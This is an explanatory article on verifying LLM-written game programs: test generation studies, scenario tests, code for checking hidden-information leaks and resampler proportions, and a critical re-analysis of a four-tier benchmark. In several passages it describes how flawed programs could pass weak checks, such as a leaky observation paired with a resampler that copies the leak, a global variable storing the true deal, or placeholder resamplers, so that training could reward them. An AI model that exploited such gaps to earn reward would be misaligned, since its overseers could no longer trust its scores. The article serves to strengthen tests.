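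In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected wrong programs that people had submitted to such sites. They compared several ways of making tests on 270 recent problems, with about 41 wrong programs per problem. The table shows three methods with 50 tests each.

| Method | Source of the expected answers | Wrong programs caught | Problems where the tests caught every wrong program |
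|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the whole test (TestChain) | The model | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Random inputs | A correct program | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| A language model studies people's right and wrong programs, then writes code that generates inputs (SAGA) | A correct program | 90.6% | 32.6% |

The first method is closest to the scenario tier, because a language model supplies both the test and the answer. The scenario tier uses about five tests per game instead of 50. The percentages don't apply directly to the scenario tier, since a few actions in a board game may be easier to judge than a hard algorithm problem. But even SAGA, which has far more information than a scenario writer, failed to catch at least one known wrong program on two-thirds of the problems.

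More tests help less than one might expect because many of them catch the same mistakes. Suppose a single test catches a wrong program with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly the results of different tests are correlated. According to the approximation that Ma, Zhang and colleagues use, n tests are then worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, no number of tests is worth more than ten independent ones. If p is 20%, the suite can't catch more than 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, of wrong programs. The two Leduc showdowns are an extreme case, because they repeat the same private cards and the same winner.

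Tests written by language models also share the models' blind spots. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that models' solutions easily passed model-written tests. Models' mistakes resembled one another more than people's did, and test suites built mainly from model output missed many of the human bugs. The researchers also submitted model-written solutions to the judging site LeetCode after they had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

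How much a pass means also depends on who wrote the program. If a share π of all programs is right, and the tests pass a share R of the right ones and F of the wrong ones, the share of passing programs that are right is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

A set of tests might pass 95% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 90% of those that pass are correct. If only 5% of its programs are correct, about 33% of those that pass the same tests are correct.

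The results in *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) show this effect. On the hardest problems, 82% of the GPT-4o programs that passed the tests were correct, compared with 56% for a small Qwen coding model. Serapio and colleagues were training an even smaller model, so they had particular reason to want tests that few wrong programs pass.

The method He and colleagues used to improve their tests would also work for games. When GPT-4o wrote the test inputs directly, only 42% of the small Qwen model's programs that passed were correct, averaged over difficulty levels. Adding code that generated larger and more varied inputs raised this to 65%. They then asked GPT-4o to describe several flawed solutions and write input generators that would break them, which raised it to 79%. Someone writing Leduc scenarios could also start by listing likely mistakes, and ignoring pairs would probably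 be one of the first.

Machine-generated tests can greatly improve on existing ones. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), extra tests and filtering cut the estimated rate of wrong programs passing from 62% to 4%. According to He and colleagues, though, 46% of the programs that pass the AlphaCode dataset's tests are correct but too slow. The scenario tier doesn't measure speed, which also matters for games because a search may run a program thousands of times per move.

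Most of these results come from old models. A study by He and colleagues found that newer models wrote better tests. On the hardest problems from one competition site, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet as the test writer raised the share of passing programs that were correct from 84% to 93%. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) still reported a substantial gap between the best models of the time and human experts, which current models have probably narrowed.

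### When tests reject right programs

Adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but it can also make right programs fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured both effects on a sample of 300 problems. Generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%. But on 134 of the 257 problems with generated tests, fewer right programs passed than before.

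Such mistakes matter more when there are only a few tests. If each of five scenarios has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. In that case, a correct program for the game can score at most 80%. In training, a program with the same mistake about the rule as the scenario would get a higher reward than a correct one.

### What better tests did for training

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, changing only the tests. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. They then evaluated both trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

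| Model | Solved on a single try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with an existing dataset's tests (TACO) | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with He and colleagues' tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the weaker tests slightly reduced the model's success on a single try. The better tests had their clearest effect when the model had ten tries, with a difference of 7.6 points, or eight problems. The single-try difference is only two or three problems, so it could easily be due to chance.

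In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed one way weak tests hold back training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. So many wrong programs passed the tests that rewards quickly rose towards the maximum, which left GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%.

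Filtering out problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the score to 17.5%. When Ye and colleagues also improved the tests, it reached 19.4%. Their method has a language model write code that generates inputs, then runs a correct program to get the answers. With the best model, the resulting tests caught 95.6% of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the TACO dataset's own tests. But language models wrote these wrong programs, so the tests might do worse against the more varied mistakes that people make.

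For the scenario tier, this means that easy scenarios can be as useless for training as impossible ones.

### Checking the answers twice

Many errors in model-written scenarios may be avoidable. When human-written solutions were available, He and colleagues ran up to eight of them on each input and kept the answers only when two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. A new game has no human-written solutions, but a tester could ask several models to write the program independently and replay each scenario in every program. If the outcomes differed, a person could reread the rule. Alternatively, a second model could work out the outcome of each scenario without seeing the first model's answer.

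If two authors each make a mistake on 5% of scenarios, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. In a set of five scenarios, the chance of at least one error is 23% with one author, but the chance that both authors are wrong on the same scenario is about 1%. The mistakes won't be fully independent, though, because models tend to go wrong in similar ways. If the rules are ambiguous, two models may well misread them in the same way, so it makes sense to use models from different developers.

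The reference programs could provide a similar check. Serapio and colleagues required them to pass the scenarios, so a correct program should have failed a wrong scenario. But the researchers also revised failing programs until they passed, which could have made a correct program match a wrong scenario. To prevent this, someone would have to examine each failure and decide whether the program or the scenario was wrong before changing either.

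He and colleagues also tried a method that needs no human-written solution. A language model writes a slow, simple program that tries every possibility, and the tester uses its answers for small inputs. In one example, the resulting tests agreed with the official judge on every submission. For generalized tic-tac-toe, a simple program could check every possible line of four squares, including diagonals, after each move. It would be too slow to use in a search but easy to get right.

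A second check can also limit the damage from a wrong test. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that solves competition problems with generated tests and a separate check. In 19 cases, faulty generated tests had rejected a correct program. The researchers ran the agent from the same point with and without those tests. It succeeded both times in 14 cases and failed both times in five, so the faulty tests never prevented a solution. With only 19 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 15%.

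None of these checks fixes gaps in what the scenarios cover. Even if two models agree on the outcome of all six Leduc scenarios, the program that ignores pairs will still pass. The tester also has to test the scenarios, for example by having a model write several plausible but wrong programs for each game. If a wrong program passes every scenario, the tester has to add another scenario.

The work and expense of checking depend on the number of games. The evaluation used seven games and, judging by the scores, 37 scenarios, few enough for one person to check by hand. He et al. spent an average of 23 cents per problem on generating tests with GPT-4o, so a few extra model calls per game would also be affordable. If a model were trained on thousands of invented games, nobody could read every scenario, and other models would have to do most of the checking.

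## How can a test tell whether a program handles hidden information correctly?

The scenarios in the third tier don't check what the players can see. A Kuhn poker program could show both players both cards and still pass every scenario.

A program that handles hidden information correctly meets three requirements:

- A player's observations reveal nothing that the rules hide from her, such as her opponent's card.
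- They reveal everything that the rules let her see, such as her own card and the betting so far.
- The resampler returns histories that could have produced what she saw, and it returns them in the right proportions.

The published fourth tier tests only part of the third requirement.

### Why tests of state changes miss these errors

A tester with a reference program might hope that comparing state changes would be enough. Aguilar Martín proved that it can't be. Each item in the test data has the form

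(s, a, s′, u),

where s is the full state before an action, a is the action, s′ is the state afterwards and u is the reward. A player's observation is a separate function of the state, and its output appears nowhere in these items. Two programs with the same state changes and different observations therefore get the same score, however much data the tester collects. Aguilar Martín admits that this is true almost by definition.

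In his masked tic-tac-toe, neither player can see the centre square, even after somebody has played there. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the program once with this rule in the prompt and once without it. The second prompt said the game had hidden information, but not what was hidden.

| Prompt | State changes correct | Observations correct | Sets of possible states correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
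| Without the rule about the centre | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

The last column shows the share of cases in which the program listed exactly the full states that fit what a player had seen. Both programs have the same value in the first column, so a test of state changes can't tell them apart.

The proof covers only data about full states. A tester who also has recordings of what the players saw can compare observations directly and easily see the error. But a direct comparison can reject good programs. In Kuhn poker, a program written by a smaller version of GPT-5.4 played as well as the reference program but matched only half of the reference observations, because it put player two's card in a different position in the list.

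Aguilar Martín also found a bug in his own instructions. They specified a function with an input named `observation`, which was also the name of another function the model was supposed to call. In Python, the name referred to the input inside the new function, so any attempt to call the other function crashed. He had blamed the model for the crashes, but they stopped in all three affected games when he renamed the input.

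### How the published test works

Serapio and colleagues have no reference observations, so they test whether a program agrees with itself. The harness plays the program at random and records what one player saw and did on each of her turns. It gives this record to the resampler and replays the history that comes back. There are four checks:

- The player's action is legal at that point in the replay.
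- Her observation is the same as in the record.
- Her action is the same as in the record.
- The replay uses up the whole record exactly.

Suppose player one gets the Queen and player two gets the King. Player one checks, player two bets, and player one calls. Player one's record has two entries, one for the check and one for the call. The resampler might return "deal Queen, deal Jack, check, bet, call".

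| Replayed action | Who acts | What the harness compares |
|---|---|---|
| Deal Queen | Chance | Nothing |
| Deal Jack | Chance | Nothing |
| Check | Player one | She sees a Queen and no betting, and she checks |
| Bet | Player two | Nothing |
| Call | Player one | She sees a Queen, a check and a bet, and she calls |

The replay passes even though player two really had the King. This is correct because player one could not have known which card player two held.

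The fourth check is there to catch histories that are too short. An empty list contains no illegal move and no wrong observation, so it would get through the other three. (The training reward also has a separate penalty for placeholder resamplers.)

Each check seems to count once per program, since the published averages are all whole percentages. If a check has to hold in every replay, a program with one bad history out of 100 fails it.

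The pseudocode makes comparisons only on the recorded player's own turns, so it never checks whether the deals and the opponent's moves are legal. If `apply_action` accepts any card name, a resampler could deal the Queen to both players and still pass. An easy fix is to check that every action in the replay is legal.

The other gap is that the harness tests the resampler only on turns where the player has already acted. A search calls the resampler earlier, while the player is still deciding, so the last entry has an observation but no action. A resampler that crashes on such an entry could pass the test and fail on the first move of a real game.

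The test also covers only the situations that random play reaches. The rarest information sets in Kuhn poker are the three in which player one has checked and now faces a bet. Each comes up in one in 12 random playthroughs. Even if the harness records both players, 20 playthroughs have an 18% chance of missing a particular one of these sets. With 100 playthroughs, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. Leduc poker has 576 information sets, and Aguilar Martín calculates that it would take about 27,000 random playthroughs to be confident of visiting them all. He also built a game called Beacon to show how much damage an error in an unvisited situation can do.

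### Where the test came from

Lehrach and colleagues, who designed the original round-trip test, considered two ways to guess what a player can't see. In hidden history inference, the language model writes a function that returns a full sequence of actions, and replaying it produces the hidden state. In hidden state inference, the function returns a state directly.

Guessing a state is simpler than guessing a history, but the guessed state may be impossible. Suppose player two holds the Queen and has seen a check. Player two's observation would be the same if player one also held a Queen, so a test that checks only the latest observation would accept that state. To replay a guessed history with two Queens, the program would have to deal the second from a deck that no longer contains one, and a program that enforces its own rules will reject the deal. Lehrach and colleagues chose histories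 for their main experiments, where guessing histories also worked slightly better.

Their published test code has a weakness that the later version avoids. It compares an observation only when the replay reaches a move the player made, so it skips her latest observation, which she hasn't acted on yet. On a player's first turn, it would therefore accept a history that deals her the wrong card. A separate check during play does compare the latest observation, and it gives the resampler up to ten tries to match it.

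Lehrach and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of training data. In the "open deck" setting, the recorded playthroughs include the hidden cards and everybody's actions. This is realistic if the designers of a new game have full access to the game, or if players show one another their cards while learning. The agent still sees only its own cards during actual play.

In the "closed deck" setting, the recordings contain only one player's observations and actions, as they would if an agent learned a new game by playing online. Here Lehrach and colleagues relied on the round-trip test and a random playthrough that fails if the game crashes or has not ended after 1,000 steps. The programs were less accurate in this setting.

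Lehrach and colleagues compare the closed-deck method to an autoencoder, a neural network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here the resampler turns observations into a hidden history, and the game program turns the history back into observations. Like an autoencoder, this method can fail by copying. A program could have a single action that contains the player's whole record, and an observation function that prints it back. It would reproduce the observations correctly without implementing the game. They rely on the written rules and the required interface to prevent this.

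A successful round trip does guarantee something about probabilities. If a history h reproduces a player's record, then

P(record) ≥ P(h),

because h is one of the ways in which the record can come about. Suppose player two sees a Queen and a check, and the players choose their actions at random. The history "deal Jack, deal Queen, check" has probability 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/12. The true probability of the record is 1/6, since player one could equally well have the King. The guarantee is only a minimum, and it doesn't require the resampler ever to return the King.

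In both settings, the recorded observations come from the real game. If a generated program leaves the player's own card out of its observations, they won't match the recordings. Serapio and colleagues take both sides of the comparison from the generated program, so a mistake in its observations appears on both sides and goes undetected.

### Possible cards in the wrong proportions

A resampler that always gives the opponent the lowest card the player doesn't hold passes all four checks in every playthrough, because every history it returns is possible. If the player has the Queen, for example, the opponent always has the Jack.

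Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows only that a history belongs to the support, the set of histories with a probability above zero. They argue that this is already very informative, because so few of a game's states fit what a player has seen. That is a good argument for a game with thousands of possible states. It is much weaker for Kuhn poker, where a player can tell from her own card which two cards her opponent might hold, and the only hard part is working out how likely each one is.

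The mistake would make a search misjudge the value of its moves. Suppose player two holds the Queen and player one bets. If player two folds, he loses one chip. If he calls, he wins two chips when player one holds the Jack and loses two when player one holds the King. The table shows how the value of calling depends on the resampler.

| How often player one has the King | Average result of calling | Average result of folding |
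|---|---|---|
| Never (the resampler above) | +2 | −1 |
| Half the time | 0 | −1 |
| Three-quarters of the time | −1 | −1 |
| Always | −2 | −1 |

With the faulty resampler, the search would always recommend calling by a wide margin. An opponent who noticed could bet only with the King and win two chips every time. A resampler that always returned the King would make player two fold every Queen, so player one could bluff him with the Jack every time.

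The third row shows that equal proportions aren't always right either. In the standard solution of Kuhn poker, if player one ever bluffs with the Jack, she bets three times as often with the King. A bet is then evidence that she holds the King, and player two does equally well by calling or folding. The right proportions depend on both the deck and how the opponent plays.

### Observations that reveal too much

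Now suppose `get_observations` gives each player both cards. The resampler only has to copy the opponent's card from the observation into the history. The replay then reproduces the observation, and the program passes all four checks.

A resampler that didn't use the leak would do worse. If it drew the opponent's card at random from the two possibilities, the replayed observation would contain the wrong card about half the time, and the program would fail the observation check. In training, the test could therefore reward a model for making its two mistakes, the leak and the resampler that uses it, consistent with each other.

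Serapio and colleagues state that the tier doesn't test for leaks and plan to add such a test. The tic-tac-toe program that showed the centre square has the same kind of error, and it would also pass the published test if its resampler fitted the program's own observations.

If people use the leaky program to run games, the players can read each other's cards. If they use it to plan moves in a game that somebody else runs, the real observations won't contain the opponent's card, so the resampler will have nothing to copy.

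Even with a working resampler, the plans would be too optimistic. Suppose player one holds the Queen, checks and faces a bet, and her opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. If she can't see the opponent's card, her best choice is to call, which gains nothing on average. In the leaky program's simulations, she calls against the Jack and folds against the King, for an average gain of (2 − 1)/2, or half a chip. The search would overvalue checking because the simulated player sees the card before deciding.

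The opposite error also passes the test. If `get_observations` returns an empty dictionary for everyone, the recorded and replayed observations always match. The resampler still has to reproduce the player's own actions, but it can deal her any card.

### Testing for leaks

Computer security has a standard definition that covers leaks of this kind. A program satisfies noninterference if its secret inputs have no effect on its public outputs. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, tested this property by running pairs of programs that differed only in their secrets. In symbols, if x and y are two starting states that look the same to an outside observer, then the results f(x) and f(y) must look the same too:

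x ≈ y implies f(x) ≈ f(y).

A test can miss a leak if it only searches the output for the secret itself. Hriţcu and colleagues used QuickCheck to randomly test simplified models of computers that label each number as secret or public. In one early bug, which QuickCheck found automatically, a program stored a public 1 in one of two memory cells, and a secret number determined which cell. The secret never appeared in the public memory, but anybody who saw where the 1 was could work it out. In all, the researchers' methods found more than 45 bugs that they had planted or made.

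A poker program can leak indirectly in the same way. If a player's observation includes the undealt card, she can deduce her opponent's card from it and her own. A test that plays the same betting with two different deals and compares everything that one player sees would catch both this leak and a direct one.

```python
def view(state, player):
    my_turn = get_current_player(state) == player
    moves = get_legal_actions(state) if my_turn else None
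    return get_observations(state)[player], moves

def views_differ(deals_a, deals_b, betting, player):
    a, b = get_initial_state(), get_initial_state()
    for act_a, act_b in zip(deals_a + betting, deals_b + betting):
        a, b = apply_action(a, act_a), apply_action(b, act_b)
        if view(a, player) != view(b, player):
            return True
    return False
```

To test player two's view when he holds the Queen, the tester would compare "deal Jack, deal Queen" with "deal King, deal Queen". If the function returns `True`, the program leaks information about the hidden card. The comparison includes the legal moves because a player sees them too, and their number or order could depend on that card.

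The code compares the views after every action. Hriţcu and colleagues found that checking individual steps could expose bugs much faster than comparing only the final results. They took the conditions they checked at each step from work Goguen and Meseguer published in 1984.

In Kuhn poker, the test can cover the whole game. Each player holds one of three cards, which leaves two possibilities for the opponent's card, so there are six pairs of deals that one of the players should be unable to tell apart. Two betting sequences, "bet, fold" and "check, bet, fold", include every situation in which the cards are still hidden. Running the test on each pair with each sequence takes twelve runs, which is enough to rule out a leak if the program behaves the same way each time. The sequences must not continue to a showdown, because the players then show their cards and a player's views of the two deals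 should differ.

The same function can test whether players see enough. If the tester changes player two's card and keeps player one's the same, player two's views must differ, so the function should return `True`. The program with empty observations would fail this test. For public actions, comparing a player's whole record is safer than comparing only the latest observation. In the version of Leduc poker that Aguilar Martín used, the betting counters reset after the first round, so different betting can lead to the same observation later. That isn't a bug if the player can remember earlier observations.

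Swapping cards is harder in a game like Gin Rummy, because the replay becomes impossible if the opponent later discards the card that the tester has swapped out. The tester can swap cards that nobody plays or draws in that playthrough, check that every action is still legal, and throw out the original and the replay as a pair if any action isn't. The harness should report how many pairs it compared, because a test that threw out every pair would pass without checking anything.

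The test needs a list of what the rules hide, because a tester who doesn't know that the centre square is secret won't think to change it. It doesn't need a reference program, and it works wherever a program stores a card within an observation.

This test also works for programs that aren't games. For a payroll system, a tester could change one employee's salary and check that everything a colleague can see stays the same. As with a showdown, there may be exceptions, such as a published total that is supposed to depend on everyone's pay.

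Resamplers can also leak hidden information. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes a system that evolves resamplers along with other parts of a game-playing program and keeps those that do well in matches. A resampler that read the opponent's real cards would give its search an unfair advantage, so each new one must pass automated anti-cheating checks before it can play.

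In the four-tier suite, the resampler receives only one player's record, but a program could get around this by saving the latest deal in a global variable. The resampler could then return the true history every time and pass all four checks. Loading a fresh copy of the program before calling the resampler would remove the saved deal.

### Testing the proportions

To test proportions, a tester first has to decide what they should be. For a history h that fits the player's record, the correct probability is

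P(h | record) = c(h) × q(h) / Σ c(h′) × q(h′),

where c is the probability of the deals and other chance events, q is the probability of the opponent's actions, and the sum covers every history that fits the record. The player's own actions don't matter, because she chose them knowing only what is in the record.

The value of q depends on the opponent's strategy, which the rules don't specify. The simplest convention is to assume that the opponent chooses at random. Each of the two histories in a Kuhn poker information set then has probability 1/2. In their prompt, Serapio and colleagues ask the resampler to choose randomly among valid histories but don't specify proportions, so a tester who wants to check the proportions should first add the convention to the prompt.

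For a game this small, a program can list every history, keep those that fit the record and calculate their exact probabilities. The test then calls the resampler many times and finds the largest difference between how often a history appears and its exact probability.

```python
from collections import Counter

def largest_gap(record, player, expected, n=2000):
    counts = Counter(tuple(resample_history(record, player))
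                     for _ in range(n))
    histories = set(counts) | set(expected)
    return max(abs(counts[h] / n - expected.get(h, 0))
               for h in histories)
```

`expected` gives the exact probability of each history. The resampler passes if the largest gap is at most 0.05. The resampler that always returns the lowest possible card has a gap of 0.5, so it fails. One that returns the Jack 60% of the time would almost certainly fail too. A correct resampler would exceed the limit in at least one of the 12 information sets about once in 10,000 runs of the whole test.

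In Leduc poker, a resampler has to account for how many cards of each rank remain. If player one holds a King, two Jacks, two Queens and one King are left, so player two should have a Jack 40% of the time, a Queen 40% and a King 20%. But the action names give only the rank, so a resampler that picks uniformly from "deal Jack", "deal Queen" and "deal King" returns each a third of the time. The published test accepts this because all three cards are possible, but the frequency test would find a gap of about 0.13.

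A tester can also compare the results with an existing resampler. OpenSpiel has one for some of its games, and its documentation uses Kuhn poker as the example. The resampler keeps the player's private information and all public information the same, and draws uniformly from the chance outcomes consistent with that information. It therefore ignores whatever the opponent's betting might reveal about his card, much like the convention above.

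Aguilar Martín's interface requires a function that returns every possible state instead of sampling them, and his test compares the result with the true set. A function that returned only the Jack would fail the first comparison, without any statistics. But the set contains no probabilities, so the search still has to assign one to each state.

Both methods become impractical as games grow. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* notes that just listing or generating the histories that fit what the players know can take substantial computation. At the start of Gin Rummy, a player sees her own ten cards and one face-up card. The opponent's ten cards could be any of more than 1.1 billion combinations of the remaining 41.

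For somewhat larger games than Kuhn poker, the tester can play the program at random and keep the playthroughs that match a given record. The kept playthroughs occur in the right proportions on average if the opponent plays at random. This is slow when the record is rare, and only about one playthrough in 2,900 would match the rarest information set in Leduc poker.

For Gin Rummy, the tester can check single cards instead of whole hands. Before the first move, each unseen card should be in the opponent's hand in about 10/41 (24%) of the resampled histories. This check would catch a resampler that always deals the same hand or favours low cards. It would miss one that deals each card at the right rate but deals certain pairs together too often, unless the tester also counted pairs.

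## What did the four-tier suite find about real models?

Serapio and colleagues ran their suite on programs written by five models. The programs passed most of the static and stress checks, but few of the scenarios and hardly any of the checks on the resampler.

### Five models and seven unfamiliar games

The dataset has 30 games. The researchers used 23 for training, including chess, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, and kept the other seven for evaluation. Four of those seven have perfect information: generalized tic-tac-toe, generalized chess, Converge and Y, in which players try to connect the three sides of a triangular board. The other three, Quadranto, Hand of War and Gin Rummy, have hidden information.

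Y and Gin Rummy are established games. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the others and published them after the release of Qwen2.5, so the model can't have been trained on them. Serapio and colleagues invented Converge with help from Gemini 3 Pro.

The study compared four versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: the original, one with fine-tuning, one with GRPO, and one with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The fine-tuning was light. It made two passes over the training data in batches of four, which comes to about a dozen updates if each training game supplied one example. GPT-4o, with no extra training, served as a comparison. Each model wrote 25 programs per game and could not repair them.

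| Model | Static checks | Random play | Scenarios | Hidden information (three games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 77.5% | 70.2% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 78.0% | 74.3% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO only | 83.3% | 75.3% | 8.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen, both | 86.3% | 75.1% | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 84.6% | 33.8% | 14.0% |

Training helped most with the interface. Only the version with both stages did clearly better on the scenarios. Serapio and colleagues write that GRPO alone generally improved rule-following in every game except Quadranto, but in their table the GRPO-only model scored below the original model in four of seven games. In Quadranto its score fell from 16.8% to 8.0%, and some of its programs never signalled that the game was over.

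The stress scores make the programs look better than they are. A program can score 80% in this tier even if no player can make a first move, and all four versions of Qwen average less than that. In Hand of War, GPT-4o got a slightly lower stress score than the original Qwen (72.0% against 72.8%) but passed three times as many scenarios.

Many of the resamplers were placeholders. The fully trained Qwen's published Quadranto program returns the same six actions every time for a given player, and GPT-4o's Gin Rummy program returns an empty list. Several of Qwen's programs contain comments saying that the function was too difficult to write in full. Serapio and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recognise their own limits. But programmers often leave such comments in unfinished code, so Qwen may just be imitating them.

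### What the averages conceal

The scenario scores vary enormously from game to game.

| Game | Qwen, original | Qwen, both stages | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 17.7% | 20.6% | 80.0% |
| Converge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Generalized chess | 1.6% | 20.8% | 33.6% |
| Y | 16.8% | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Quadranto | 16.8% | 15.2% | 33.6% |
| Hand of War | 5.6% | 9.6% | 18.4% |
| Gin Rummy | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

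Generalized chess and Y account for almost 90% of Qwen's improvement. In the other five games, the average gain is less than one point. On Y, the trained 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o.

Both games have a close relative among the training games. One is related to chess and the other to Havannah, which is also about connecting sides of a board. That can't be the whole explanation, because tic-tac-toe was also a training game and its generalized version improved by only 2.9 points.

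Even the low scores may overstate how well the programs implement the rules. In two of the seven scenarios for generalized tic-tac-toe, the correct result is that the game continues. A program that records moves and alternates turns but never detects a win would pass both and score 28.6%. No version of Qwen scored that high. The paper prints scenarios for only two games, neither of them Y, so it's hard to tell how much of the 34.4% comes from applying the winning rule correctly.

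On Converge, programs could do well on the first two tiers and still get the rules wrong. The original Qwen's programs scored 92.0% on static checks and 78.4% on random play but failed every scenario. The fully trained version's programs also failed every scenario. GPT-4o passed about half of them, so the scenarios weren't impossible.

The scenarios may partly explain the poor results in Gin Rummy. A fixed sequence of actions that names particular cards can't work reliably on a program that shuffles the deck in `get_initial_state`, as GPT-4o's does.

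Fine-tuning at first lowered Qwen's static score on Gin Rummy from 49.7% to 31.4%, which Serapio and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They found syntax errors where Qwen had put the game's actions into a list pattern learned from the training programs.

Syntax errors can't explain all the failed static checks. The same 25 programs passed 70 of 125 random-play stress checks (56.0%, with five checks per program). If a program that doesn't load gets no stress points, at least 14 must have loaded. Those programs earned 55 static points between them, so on average they failed at least three of the seven static checks. If the suite does give stress points to programs that don't load, that would be a worse problem.

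GRPO raised the static score for Gin Rummy to 67.4%, with or without fine-tuning first. Gin Rummy also accounted for most of the fully trained model's improvement on the random stress tests. The game's stress score rose by 29.6 points, compared with an average of 0.8 points in the other six games.

All of the improvement on hidden information came from Gin Rummy as well, where Qwen went from passing three checks out of 100 to nine. But when the researchers looked at a few of the trained models' Gin Rummy programs, the resamplers still returned a constant list or the player's last action, as the original model's had. The score probably rose because more programs loaded and a few of them passed a check by luck.

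### How strong is the evidence?

Serapio and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 44.3% to 50.3% for the original Qwen's overall score and 51.0% to 55.4% for the fully trained version. They calculated both from 175 programs, treating each program as independent evidence. But 25 answers to the same prompt tend to share the same mistakes. The intervals therefore show how much the scores might vary if the models wrote more programs for these seven games, but give little information about how the models would score on a new game.

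One can estimate that by treating each game as a single observation and looking at how much its score changed. The intervals below are rough because the samples are small, especially where there are only three games instead of seven.

| Tier | Average gain from both stages | 95% interval across games |
|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 8.8 points | 2.3 to 15.4 |
| Random play | 4.9 points | −5.5 to 15.3 |
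| Scenarios | 5.9 points | −2.2 to 14.0 |
| Hidden information | 2.0 points | −6.6 to 10.6 |

Of the individual tiers, only static checks show an improvement clearly distinguishable from zero. The overall gain is also distinguishable from zero, with an interval of 1.4 to 10.4 points, and scores improved on all seven games. So training probably helped, but the evidence that it taught Qwen to follow the rules of unfamiliar games is weak. The paper also reports only one trained model of each kind, so we don't know how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

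Another problem is that the reward and the final score come from the same kind of suite. Qwen couldn't memorise the evaluation games' scenarios because the games were new, but it could still learn general habits that earn points, such as returning the right types, without getting better at writing games. A separate measure would show whether this happened, for example matches between a search using the generated program and one using a correct program. Serapio and colleagues leave that to future work.

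### Training without the scenarios

A small experiment in the appendix comes closest to an independent check. The researchers trained another version of Qwen with both stages but left the scenarios out of the reward, so the scenario tier measured something that training had not directly rewarded. They then compared five programs per game from each version.

The results for the individual games give an average scenario score of 10.6% without the scenarios, not the printed 3.3%. The rise to 13.0% with the scenarios is therefore much smaller than the printed averages suggest. Two other averages in the same row as the 3.3% are also wrong.

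| Tier | With scenarios in the reward | Without them, as printed | Without them, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 87.3% | 78.0% | 84.5% |
| Random play | 79.3% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Scenarios | 13.0% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Hidden information | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference in the scenario tier is therefore 2.4 points, not 9.7. In raw numbers, the programs passed 25 of 185 scenario runs with the full reward and 20 when the reward left out the scenarios. Scores rose in the four perfect-information games, fell in Quadranto and Hand of War, and stayed at zero in Gin Rummy.

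A gap of five passes is too small to show that rewarding scenarios helps. Results from samples this small also vary a lot. For example, the fully trained model passed none of 125 scenario runs for Converge in the main evaluation, but two of 25 here.

### What newer models can do

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Qwen2.5-3B was small even then, so none of these scores measures what current models can do. The newer results below come from other tests, and the numbers aren't directly comparable. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that a compilation rate, a share of tests passed and an average rubric score are different quantities even when all three are percentages.

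The nearest comparison is the benchmark in *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It tested 14 models on writing 15 small video games, such as Snake and Tetris, from detailed specifications that changed some of the usual rules. The models wrote each game in four files, with reasoning switched off and no feedback from running the code. These are four of the results, each out of 100.

| Model | Does it run? | Does it follow the specification? |
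|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 73.3 | 72.9 |
| Mistral Small | 74.1 | 25.6 |

Syntax is no longer much of an obstacle, as 99.2% of the 630 programs in this comparison parsed correctly. But only 61.6% kept running for five seconds. Of the 387 that passed every check on running, 87 still scored below 60 for following the specification.

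The models did best at creating the required objects, with an average of 80.8, and much worse at rules (45.7) and at goals and endings (44.1). This resembles the gap between the early and late tiers in the older experiment, but some of the gap may come from the evaluation. A language model judge scores each requirement mainly from a short controlled run, and a requirement can get zero if the run never triggers the behaviour, which is more likely for endings than for objects. The judge also deducts points for mechanics that the specification didn't ask for. Its ranking of programs agreed fairly well with that of human reviewers (a correlation of 0.78), but its scores could still be too high or too low overall.

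Cai and colleagues also made nine variants of each game by changing a rule or another design detail, and ran six models on them. If the models mostly reproduced familiar versions from memory, they should have scored lower on the variants. In 90 comparisons, the average score on the variants was lower 47 times and higher 43 times. Vague descriptions lowered scores far more. In a test of three models, replacing a vague description with a detailed one raised the average overall score from 50.6 to 68.6.

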